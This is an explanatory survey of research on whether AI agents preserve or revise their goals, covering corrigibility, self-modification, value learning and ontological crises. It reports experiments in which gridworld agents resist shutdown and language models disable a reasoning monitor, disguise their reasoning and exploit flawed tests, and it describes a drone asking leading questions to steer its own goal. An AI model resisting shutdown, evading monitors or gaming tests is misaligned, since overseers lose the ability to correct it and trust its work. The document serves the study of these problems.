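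AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist correction by the people responsible for it. The obvious ways to make an agent corrigible can backfire. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to reach a target square on a grid. On the way it must cross a square that sometimes sends it a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. With no added penalty or reward, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers penalise refusal, it detours to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it deliberately triggers requests.

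Hudson proposes a way to convert almost any goal into one that leads an agent to accept updates. The designers first let the agent refuse any update without penalty by saying so when it chooses an action, so it gains nothing from going out of its way to press the button. They also make the agent care only about the reward for its current action. That reward is the total the agent would expect under its original goal if it took this action and refused all updates, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them.

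Suppose that under the original goal the direct route is worth 8 if the agent refuses to shut down but only 4 if it accepts, because it will often fail to arrive. Going by way of the button is worth 7 either way. With a bonus of 0.1, the values become:

| Action | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 4 | 8.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 7 | 7 |
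| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 7 | 7.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and shuts down if asked. It has no reason to trigger a request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one comes.

This doesn't contradict the argument for goal preservation, because Hudson's agent cares only about the present action, like the Gandhi who would swallow the pill. It still acts as though it were planning ahead, because its reward for the present action is a forecast. It also has no reason to type the chess command to get a perfect score. It receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the command would take effect too late to change the reward.

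Hudson proves that, until someone first requests an update, the converted agent does as well by the original goal as the original agent would. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, and that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to the goal behind them. Everitt and colleagues make similar assumptions. In practice, interfering with the update channel must also take the agent at least a little effort, because otherwise it would have no reason to avoid interfering.

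Grid experiments compared the converted goal with three other methods: ordinary training, rewards for accepting updates, and forced acceptance. The converted goal usually produced the intended behaviour in tests of whether an agent would accept shutdown, while the other methods almost never did. But when a fruit-picking agent was tested on whether it would accept a new goal, large rewards for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the converted goal.

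Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt gave them the converted goal instead, this fell to 1.0%, and the share of cases in which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, so the converted goal made them less likely to evade the monitor but no more honest. Because the experiment only described the goal in a prompt, it shows that the models can follow such a description, but not that training would give them such a goal.

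An agent that accepts updates to its goals also accepts harmful ones. Hudson warns that someone who controlled the update channel could replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action, which is probably impossible in any complicated world. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops this assumption. It studies agents that have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, discount the future too steeply, or choose actions slightly worse than the best available.

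The ability to self-modify does no extra harm in the first three cases. The agent still pursues its slightly wrong aims perfectly, so it never changes itself in a way that would serve those aims less well. If γ is 0.9 and the utility function is never off by more than 0.01, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of a possible 10, however long the agent runs.

An agent that chooses imperfectly can do much worse. Suppose it always settles for a plan within 0.1 of the best one. A modification that ruins everything from step 45 onwards would lose it the full 10 at that point, but seen from step 1 the loss is only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. This is within the agent's margin of error, so it may accept the modification. In general, if the margin is ε, the loss at step t can be as large as about ε/γᵗ⁻¹, until nothing is left to lose. With these numbers, it can reach about 1 by step 23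 and the full 10 by step 45. Making the agent ten times more accurate only postpones the total loss to step 67. If an agent can't modify itself and stays within 0.1 of the best choice at every step, its loss at any step is at most 0.1.

Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case, and they assume that nobody corrects the agent. The agent also never loses more than 0.1 by its own discounted calculation. The decline matters if its designers care about step 45 as much as step 1 and included a discount only because planning far ahead was too hard to compute. An agent that knew it was fallible might be more reluctant to modify itself, but this is an open question. In this model the knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its own mistakes would be subject to the same error.

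If the margin of error is zero, the result reduces to Theorem 16, except that Tětek and colleagues say it holds only "almost surely", so it could fail for percept sequences with probability zero. This should make no difference in the original model, because Everitt and colleagues give every possible percept a positive probability.

A self-modifying agent may also change how it learns, as the Gödel machine can. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) asks when an apparently rational self-modification would destroy the conditions that make learning possible. For example, an agent might improve its results today by adopting a much more flexible kind of model. But a model that is flexible enough can fit almost any finite set of examples, so fitting them doesn't guarantee that it will do well on new ones. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral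 One* (2026), general guarantees of learning hold only if the flexibility of the agent's models has a fixed limit. Without one, an agent could accept every correction its designers made and still repeat the same mistakes in new situations.

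## Marian and the blue wall: is it irrational to drop a goal?

The realistic chess program does not change its utility function because it judges every later step by the function it has now. Whether rationality requires an agent to judge the future this way is a separate question. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that means-rationality, at least, does not require an agent to keep its goals.

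In one of their examples, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. On Monday she can press a button that will preserve her goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, the goal will be gone by Tuesday and she will never finish the wall. She paints all day Monday without pressing the button, and on Tuesday she leaves the wall half blue.

Marian has the goal on Monday and paints, but by Tuesday she no longer has it and does no painting. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, so means-rationality alone doesn't forbid her to drop the goal. They call this the timing problem, although their argument depends less on timing than on what it is to have a goal.

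They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so Marian would be rational to press the button. They claim only that she would not be irrational if she didn't. They also don't predict that agents will drop their goals, and a means-rational machine might keep the same goal for a thousand years. But Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict what almost any advanced agent would do, whatever its goals, from the fact that it pursues them rationally. If rationality permits both keeping a goal and dropping it, their prediction needs another premise.

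The argument doesn't cover reasons of well-being or morality for keeping a goal. Suppose the last person on earth wants her values to be consistent, then drops this goal and lets them become inconsistent. If consistency was improving her life, she has harmed herself, but she hasn't failed to take the means to an end. A machine with no well-being couldn't harm itself in this way. Gandhi thinks murder is wrong, which may give him a moral reason not to turn himself into a murderer. But the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold even if there are no moral facts, so its defenders can't appeal to that reason. This may explain why Gandhi's refusal seems much more compelling than a decision to press Marian's button. Yudkowsky's explanation doesn't need morality, though, because his Gandhi refuses out of a desire for fewer murders, just as Marian wants a blue wall.

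### Two readings of "take the means"

Philosophers disagree about what exactly means-rationality requires. Suppose Marian intends to paint the wall and believes that she must buy paint to do it. We can state the requirement in two ways:

- **Narrow scope:** if Marian intends to paint the wall and believes she must buy paint to do it, then rationality requires her to intend to buy paint.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if Marian intends to paint the wall and believes she must buy paint to do it, she intends to buy paint.

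The word "requires" covers more in the second sentence than in the first. On the narrow-scope reading, once Marian intends to paint the wall and believes she needs paint, she must intend to buy it. The wide-scope reading only rules out having that intention and belief without intending to buy the paint. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes it as a requirement either to intend the means or not to intend the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways for Marian to comply: she can intend to buy the paint, give up on painting the wall, or stop believing that she needs paint.

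If Marian sees the price of paint and drops her intention to paint the wall, she satisfies the wide-scope requirement. On the narrow-scope reading, she hasn't done what rationality required of her, but the requirement stops applying once she drops the intention. Neither reading separately requires her to keep the intention.

One objection to the wide-scope reading is that it treats all three ways of complying alike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two. If Marian still has every reason to think that walls need paint, she shouldn't give up that belief just to make her attitudes consistent. So an agent can satisfy the requirement and still respond badly, and a defender of goal preservation could say that dropping a goal is sometimes a bad response too.

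The readings also don't settle Marian's original case, because on Monday she still intends to finish the wall. She believes that she must press the button to do so, but she doesn't press it. If pressing the button is a means like buying paint, the wide-scope requirement forbids this combination, and under the narrow-scope requirement she must press. She could avoid violating either requirement by dropping the goal at once instead of letting it lapse overnight, but it would be odd if that determined whether she was rational. To defend her, Southan and colleagues have to explain how pressing the button differs from buying paint.

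### Declining to press

The delay objection, as they call it, is that Marian goes wrong on Monday, when she declines to press, and the damage merely appears later. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack something it needs. If Marian poured away her paint on Monday night, she would still want a blue wall on Tuesday but be unable to produce one. They think it is different when she will lack the goal itself, because she then fails to achieve it only after she has stopped having it.

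Critics of the paper have replied that failing is neither necessary nor sufficient for being irrational. An agent is irrational when it declines to take a means that it knows to be necessary. The guest singing on the windowsill of the burning hotel is irrational before the flames reach him, and would be even if a fireman rescued him. On this view, Marian is irrational when she decides not to press, because she wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it.

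This reply seems right, and a case about a will supports it. Suppose a woman wants her niece to inherit her house and knows that this requires signing a will, but she never signs one. Her goal fails only after her death, when she no longer has any goals, yet she has plainly neglected a necessary means. Southan and colleagues could limit their exemption to cases where the missing means is the goal itself, which would exclude her signature. But their reason for the exemption, that the failure comes when the agent no longer has the goal, seems to cover her too. They might answer that she never gave up her goal, so it is still in some sense hers. They would then need to explain why it matters how an agent loses a goal.

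The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, whose work Andreou (2023) discusses, thinks someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. For example, a man who intends to write a novel this year doesn't have to write on any particular evening, but he is irrational if he takes every evening off. His case differs from Marian's because he has his goal all year, while she loses hers halfway. But if Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she isn't irrational on Monday or on Tuesday.

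### Failing by "the goal" and by "her goal"

A second objection is that a goal applies even to futures in which the agent no longer has it. If Marian now wants the wall to be blue on Tuesday night, a half-blue wall that night is worse by her current goal, whatever she wants by then.

Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. A critic counts no failures if she keeps the goal and one if she drops it, so by her Monday goal she should keep it. Southan and colleagues count no failures either way, because they would say that the goal she fails to meet on Tuesday is no longer hers. An agent can use its present goal to assess the future and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

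Some goals do work like this. Derek Parfit described certain desires as conditional on their own persistence. Someone who books a table at a Thai restaurant for Friday probably wants to eat there only if she still feels like it on Friday. If she doesn't, she has lost nothing she cared about. Ronya's interest in cake may be similar. But a father who wants his daughter to be safe next year wants this whether or not he will still care about her then. Love or morality, rather than means-rationality, might give him his reason to go on caring, but a machine that loves nobody could have a goal with the same structure, such as having a blue wall on Tuesday whether or not it still wants one then.

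Some critics go further and doubt that Marian has a goal at all if she doesn't mind losing it. An employee who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but doesn't care whether he finishes it, is probably not telling the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the related suggestion that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to intend or desire something. A defender of the timing argument can reply that the definition of a terminal goal doesn't require this kind of caring, and that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would care about its ends as people do. Still, a tendency to pursue an end would normally include some tendency to avoid foreseeable obstacles to it, such as losing the goal.

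### Present values and later values

Critics have also described the dispute as a choice between two ways of adding up the value of Marian's future. She could score each future state by her present values, as the realistic agent does, or by the values she will have when it arrives, as the hedonistic agent does.

Suppose that on Monday Marian values a finished wall at 1 and a half-finished one at 0. If she presses the button, there is a 10% chance that rain will stop her from finishing. If she doesn't, she will wake up wanting only to leave the wall as it is. She is sure to achieve that, and will then value it at 1. A third way of scoring counts only failures at a goal she has at the time.

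| What she counts on Tuesday | Press | Don't press | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value by Monday's goal | 0.9 | 0 | Press |
| Value by Tuesday's goal | 0.9 | 1 | Don't press |
| Expected failures at a goal she then has | 0.1 | 0 | Don't press |

Without the rain, she would be indifferent on the second and third counts. With it, an agent that wanted to minimise failures of the third kind would have a reason to drop any goal it might not achieve. Southan and colleagues describe what means-rationality forbids. They don't recommend that agents minimise these failures, which would be a strange way to pursue a goal. They also don't assume that Marian is hedonistic, since they don't count satisfying a new goal in her favour.

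So the two sums don't show that the paper covertly assumes a hedonistic agent, but they do support the critics on the main point. In standard decision theory, an agent should choose by the preferences it has when it chooses, and those preferences rank whole outcomes, including what happens on Tuesday. If the first row of the table reflects Marian's preferences, then on Monday she turns down an option worth 0.9 for one worth 0, which is a mistake by her own standards at the time.

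The timing argument still applies to agents whose goals don't take this form. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents the usual argument for keeping a utility function as one about an entity "purely fixated" on maximising it. But this fixation is an added assumption, since an entity can take suitable means to whatever ends it has at each moment without being fixated in this way.

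Some critics think the argument works only for extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine can choose between two actions that each make ten paperclips today, but the second also changes its goal to baking cakes. If it cares only about today's paperclips, it has no preference between them. If it cares about all its paperclips over ten days, it will prefer the first action, which leads to 100 rather than ten. It would prefer the first even if it looked only two days ahead. Defenders reply that their claim is about what rationality requires of any agent, however far ahead it looks. But a far-sighted machine's present goal already covers tomorrow's paperclips, which brings back the second objection.

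### What it takes to promote a goal

Even if Marian isn't required to press the button, she may have a reason to. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He thinks almost all philosophers accept that whether an agent has an instrumental reason to do something depends on whether doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or they want to get wet instead.

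Sharadin applies this to the acquisition of extreme levels of physical resources. The corresponding argument for goal preservation would be:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever an agent's goals are, keeping them promotes them.
3. So almost any agent has an instrumental reason to keep its goals.

He accepts the first premise but argues that, for resources, the second isn't supported by either of two accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit. He also argues that accepting either account undermines the worrying conclusion. He says his argument can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour, such as acquiring extreme power or influence. The case for expecting goal preservation seems stronger than the case for expecting resource acquisition.

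A probabilistic account says, roughly, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Suppose Marian has a 90% chance of getting a blue wall if she presses the button and a 5% chance if she doesn't, because a neighbour might finish it. Pressing the button then clearly promotes her goal. Whether extra resources promote it depends on the amount, since a few tins of paint would help her but a warehouse full of paint probably wouldn't. Extreme efforts to protect a goal, like the paperclip maker's vault, resemble the warehouse, so the probabilistic account supports keeping a goal but not going to extremes to protect it.

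A fit-based account is harder to apply because the answer depends on what has to fit what. On one version, an action promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the goal describes. If we count what happens on Tuesday, pressing the button promotes Marian's goal, because it leads to a blue wall instead of a half-blue one. If we count only the immediate effect, pressing doesn't promote her goal, because the wall looks the same either way. But buying paint wouldn't promote her goal by that standard either, which suggests that counting only immediate effects is too narrow to explain instrumental reasons in general.

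Others reject the first premise. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz argues that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. If wanting something doesn't by itself create reasons, then merely wanting a blue wall gives Marian no reason to press the button. But it also gives her no reason to buy paint, so the problem isn't specific to goal preservation.

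Southan and colleagues can accept the conclusion, because an agent can have a reason to do something without being irrational if it doesn't do it. Marian might have a better reason to do something else. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites their paper, along with those of Gallow and Sharadin, as pushback against the argument from instrumental convergence, and makes a similar point about self-preservation. Surviving may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing what its goals are and how much each one counts. If the button were an hour's drive away and Marian had promised that hour to her mother, she might reasonably decide not to press it. In the original example, however, she has nothing better to do. If she sees a good reason to press the button and none against it, it is hard to see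 how refusing could be rational.

Critics also give a different reason to expect machines to preserve their goals. People mostly judge the future by their present values, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that work differently, so engineers may well build machines that judge it this way too. A defender of the timing argument can accept this, since it is a prediction about the machines people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted one that would also cover minds unlike any we know.

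## An agent whose goal turns out not to fit the world

Marian knows exactly what a blue wall is, and the only question is whether she will go on wanting one. An agent can also learn something about the goal itself. It may find out which of two things it wants, that its goal refers to something that doesn't exist, or perhaps that its goal isn't worth pursuing. In many of these cases, an agent that changes course hasn't changed its terminal goal, though it may seem to have.

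### Learning without revising

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) mentions a machine whose goal depends on whether a conjecture about prime numbers is true. Suppose it wants paperclips if the conjecture is false and staples if it is true, has enough wire for 100 of either, and gives the conjecture a 30% chance of being true. Making paperclips then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70 and making staples 0.3 × 100 = 30, so it makes paperclips. If it later proves the conjecture, the values become 0 for paperclips and 100 for staples, so it switches to staples.

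The machine's goal has not changed, though someone watching the factory might think it had. Its utility function still ranks combinations of a product and a mathematical fact the same way, and it never ranked paperclips above staples as such. Miller and colleagues add that the machine might delete the part about paperclips to save memory, much as the underwater probe might delete its section on shipwrecks. The machine would be wise to check the proof before deleting anything.

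In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed building machines that are uncertain about their whole utility function. Human values are too complicated for engineers to write down, so the machine would have to learn them. As the online reference entry *Value learning* explains, it would consider every possible utility function and weight each by its probability. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, writes the resulting value of a possible world w as

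Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) × P(Uᵢ is the right function | w).

If the machine gives one function a probability of 0.2 and another 0.8, and a world is worth 10 under the first and 5 under the second, that world's expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.

The designers still have to specify what makes a function the right one. In Bostrom's example, they tell the machine to realise whatever values someone has described in an envelope. The machine's behaviour might change completely as it learns more about the author, but Bostrom concludes that only its beliefs about its goal change, while the goal itself stays the same.

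However, learning about a goal can differ from learning about prime numbers. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent's present values affect its willingness to learn new ones. A forum discussion called *Value learners and wireheading* uses the example of a drone to explain Dewey's proposal. The drone has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know where. The customer is equally likely to want it at home or at the office. The drone always reaches the home but reaches the office only 60% of the time. It can ask the customer a plain question, or a leading one that will always get the answer "home".

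| What the drone does | Value if the answer is only evidence of what the customer wants | Value if the answer itself fixes the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a plain question | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Asks a leading question | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 |

In the first column, the drone learns nothing from the leading question, so it asks the plain one. In the second, the drone has a reason to steer itself towards the easier goal. Nobody can change a fact about prime numbers this way. Petersen calls the temptation "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, and compares it to deciding that we never wanted the grapes we can't reach. Armstrong works out when the problem arises for some types of agent, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

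### The corridor with an extra cell

Unlike a proof about prime numbers, a new theory of physics might change what the terms in an agent's goal refer to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep some region at a particular temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

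De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what its environment contains. The argument for goal preservation doesn't apply here, because the agent can't use a function about atoms to score options it no longer describes in terms of atoms. It has to translate the function before it can plan.

Defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, such as a reward signal, avoids the crisis because these stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the region's temperature, for which the signal is only a proxy, and an agent that cared about the signal might tamper with it, as the chess program might hack its chessboard.

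He instead looks for a map from the new model to the old one. Each model has a finite list of states that the agent can't observe directly. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The actions and observations are the same in both models. The map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

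De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the models behave, not on how their states are labelled. If the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one, and requires that each model can simulate the other. If we start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. A state and its translation should also lead the agent to expect roughly the same observations.

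To measure how far a pair of maps falls short, he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is zero when the probabilities in Q match those in P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation. He picks the maps that minimise the total of these mismatches:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The first two terms measure how well the old model stands in for the new one, and the last two measure the reverse.

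In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program that started from random maps and kept making small improvements produced the following translation:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility |
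|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

So the agent should go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also says that the maps nearly undo each other, so translation loses little information. This is true of the end cells, but the middle cell of the new corridor has only about a 28% chance of being mapped back to itself.

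The example is easy because the agent's goal was at one end. Suppose it had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, which was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, cell 4 is one step from the right end and cell 3 is two steps from the left end. De Blanc's map gives cell 4 a utility of 1 and cell 3 about a half, so the agent would stand in cell 4. But nothing in its old goal favoured describing the target by its distance from the right end, because both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor.

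The method is arbitrary in other ways too. The program found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs, so an agent that stopped after an unlucky run might end up with a different goal. Suppose also that an agent's only action moves it back and forth between two rooms that look the same, and it wants to be in the first. Because the method ignores labels, matching each room to itself and swapping the two rooms fit equally well, but they give the agent opposite goals. The method also requires every new state to map to some mixture of old ones, so it always produces a translation, even when nothing in the new model closely resembles what the agent cared about.

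De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He doesn't cover continuous models or agents whose sensors have changed. He suggests that before turning the agent on, programmers might translate its utility function into every model it could come to believe. Discovering the fifth cell would then be like proving the conjecture, since the agent would already have a utility for each possibility. But the programmers would have to decide in advance what "the third cell" would mean.

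Another way to translate a goal is to ask what it was for. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people's values are connected through a hierarchy of expected-value calculations, in which many values serve more basic ones, and that this makes it possible to predict what people would value in new circumstances. If the agent wanted the third cell because it had a socket, it should look for the socket. This method doesn't help with a terminal goal, which has no further purpose.

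Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, asks what we would do if someone gave us a goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. We could take the goal as that person understood it, in which case nobody can achieve it, or we could ask what they would have meant if they had known modern chemistry. The second reading is easy if they wanted to keep phlogiston out of a warehouse, because they probably wanted to prevent fires. If they wanted phlogiston for its own sake, it is hard to see what they should want now.

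### Desire as belief

None of these discoveries shows that a goal was a bad one to have. On Hume's view no discovery could, since a desire can't be true or false. One way to oppose him is to say that a rational agent desires things exactly as much as she believes them to be good, so that any evidence about what is good changes her desires. The philosopher David Lewis argued that this is impossible. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out his version of the thesis, which he called Desire as Belief:

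V(A) = C(A°)

V(A) is how much the agent desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is her degree of belief, and A° is the claim that A is good.

Pacuit's lecture slides *Rationality* (2011) give a short version of the argument. Lewis assumed Invariance, the condition that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. According to the thesis, the agent's desire for A is C(A°) before she learns A and C(A°|A) afterwards. Under Invariance these must be equal, so whether she thinks A is true can never affect how likely she thinks A is to be good.

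Ordinary evidence can break this rule. Let A be the claim that the town will build a bridge, and A° the claim that building it would be good. A woman gives each claim a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent. The four combinations each have a probability of 1/4, and C(A°) and C(A°|A) are both 1/2. Then a reliable engineer tells her that the town will not build the bridge if building it would be good. This rules out the combination in which both claims are true and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. C(A°) is now 1/3, but C(A°|A) is 0. By the thesis, the strength of her desire for the bridge should be 1/3 now and would fall to 0 if she learned that the town was building it, which violates Invariance. To satisfy both the thesis and Invariance, she would have to ignore the engineer.

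Hájek and Pettit reply that Lewis holds the meaning of A° fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If "good" depends partly on her state of mind, as "good by my lights" does, then A° may be a different claim after she has spoken to the engineer, and the proof fails. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any desire we can find some claim that the agent believes to the same degree, and this gives us no reason to say that the claim is about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories do make what is right or good depend on the agent in this way. Their reply seems to preserve a necessary connection between belief and desire, but it offers less to someone who hoped that facts independent of an agent's mind could show her goals to be mistaken.

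Others reject Lewis's assumptions. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. But they also refute, without assuming Invariance, every version of the thesis that has only two levels of goodness. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, claims that Lewis's argument rests on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

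Even if Lewis was right, he refuted only one exact equation between desire and belief. A woman can still want to promote what is good and change her plans as she learns more about what that is. She might value the bridge at C(A°|A), the probability that it is good if the town builds it, and lower that value to 0 after talking to the engineer. But then she resembles the machine that switched to staples, and her terminal goal is "whatever is good". A Humean can accept this, because the woman wanted to promote the good before she learned anything about bridges.

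### Reflecting on ends

Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world might well change its final goal by thinking about it. Part of his argument is that the meaning of a goal can become unclear. A machine built to make paperclips might wonder whether a bent wire still counts as a paperclip once it has used up all the paper and everyone who could clip it. If it decides that the wire doesn't count, it will stop long before it has converted the universe into paperclips. Exact specifications don't fully solve the problem, he says, since even the definition of the metre depends on light, the vacuum and the second, and therefore on theories that may turn out to be wrong. This seems right in principle, but a definition can change without making much practical difference. The redefinition of the metre in 1983, for example, didn't affect everyday measurements.

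He also argues that a generally intelligent machine would know that a goal gets its force from some higher value or principle, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. This describes instrumental goals well, but not terminal ones. If the machine judges making paperclips by a higher value, that value was its terminal goal. If it has no such value, it might learn that nothing justifies making paperclips and still go on making them, because its goal never depended on a justification.

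Totschnig accuses his opponents of modelling future machines on today's programs, which carry out their tasks blindly. The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that he in turn projects human self-images onto AI. Müller and Cannon make an argument similar to Totschnig's, pointing out that even humans can reconsider their goals. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung replies that a superintelligence may have this ability too, and may even know which goals are morally adequate, but that in most situations it would still lack an instrumental reason to adopt them.

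Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, states the difficulty as a dilemma, which he names after Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by a further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn better final goals. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he is better for it. We could say he always wanted happiness and was wrong about how to get it, but happiness is so vague that working out what it consists in is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal.

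Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making vague ends more precise. His later paper uses the case of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had an offer from Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two options on ten objectives, but Petersen imagines just three. Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. If the Raiffas weight these objectives at 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If they weight them at 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. They could say that they want whichever life is better for them, but that goal doesn't determine the weights.

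The Raiffas' problem shows a limit to explaining all such revision as applying a deeper goal. That explanation works well for the machine with the envelope, because the envelope contains a definite goal. The formal argument for goal preservation also starts from a definite utility function. But if an agent's goal leaves the weights open, more than one way of setting them may fit the goal equally well, and wanting to preserve the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

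Petersen thinks agents settle such questions by looking for overall coherence among their beliefs and desires. He grants that maximal coherence could then be called the agent's true, fixed final goal, which sounds like the first half of his own dilemma. He also says no agent could seek only coherence, since it needs some desires to begin with. Someone who can't reach the grapes could restore coherence by building a ladder or by ceasing to want them. Which is better depends on the person's other beliefs and desires.

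In the earlier paper, Petersen then argues that a superintelligence reasoning this way would come to respect the goals of its designers and of everyone else. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He admits that his argument may not apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to need no learning, such as making objects of an exact alloy, shape and size.

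Some contributors to AI forums argue that a machine would question its goals once it noticed that its designers had supplied them. But wanting goals of one's own is itself a fairly specific goal, and there is no reason to expect every machine to have it. A related argument seems more plausible. It holds that engineers may be unable to build highly intelligent machines with fixed terminal goals, and that the machines they do build may be as confused about their goals as people are. Such machines would have to work out what they wanted by something like philosophical reasoning, and there might be no clear answer to whether they had discovered their goals or changed them.

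## Deterrence and the prisoner's dilemma: changing preferences in order to satisfy them

The thumbtack enthusiast offered the paperclip machine two million paperclips to change its goal. People face milder incentives to change what they want. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, mentions a teenager who wants his classmates to accept him and learns that they only accept people who don't need their approval, so he has to want their acceptance less in order to get it.

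MacIntosh calls deterrence and the prisoner's dilemma paradoxical choice situations. In these situations, other people respond to an agent's preferences, and they respond the way the agent wants only if those preferences change. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents does not cover such cases.

### A threat nobody wants to carry out

Suppose a government wants as few people as possible to die, whichever side they are on. A hostile power will attack unless it expects retaliation. The attack would kill 50 million people, and retaliating would kill another 50 million without saving anyone, since there would be no later attacks to deter. So after an attack, the government would prefer not to retaliate. If the hostile power knows this, the government can't credibly threaten to retaliate, and the hostile power will attack.

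Suppose the government could come to want retaliation after an attack more than it wanted to limit deaths, and that this would cut the chance of an attack to 1%. The expected number of deaths would fall from 50 million to 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million. The government's wish to minimise deaths would then give it a reason to acquire a preference that might double them. MacIntosh calculates this slightly differently and gets the same result.

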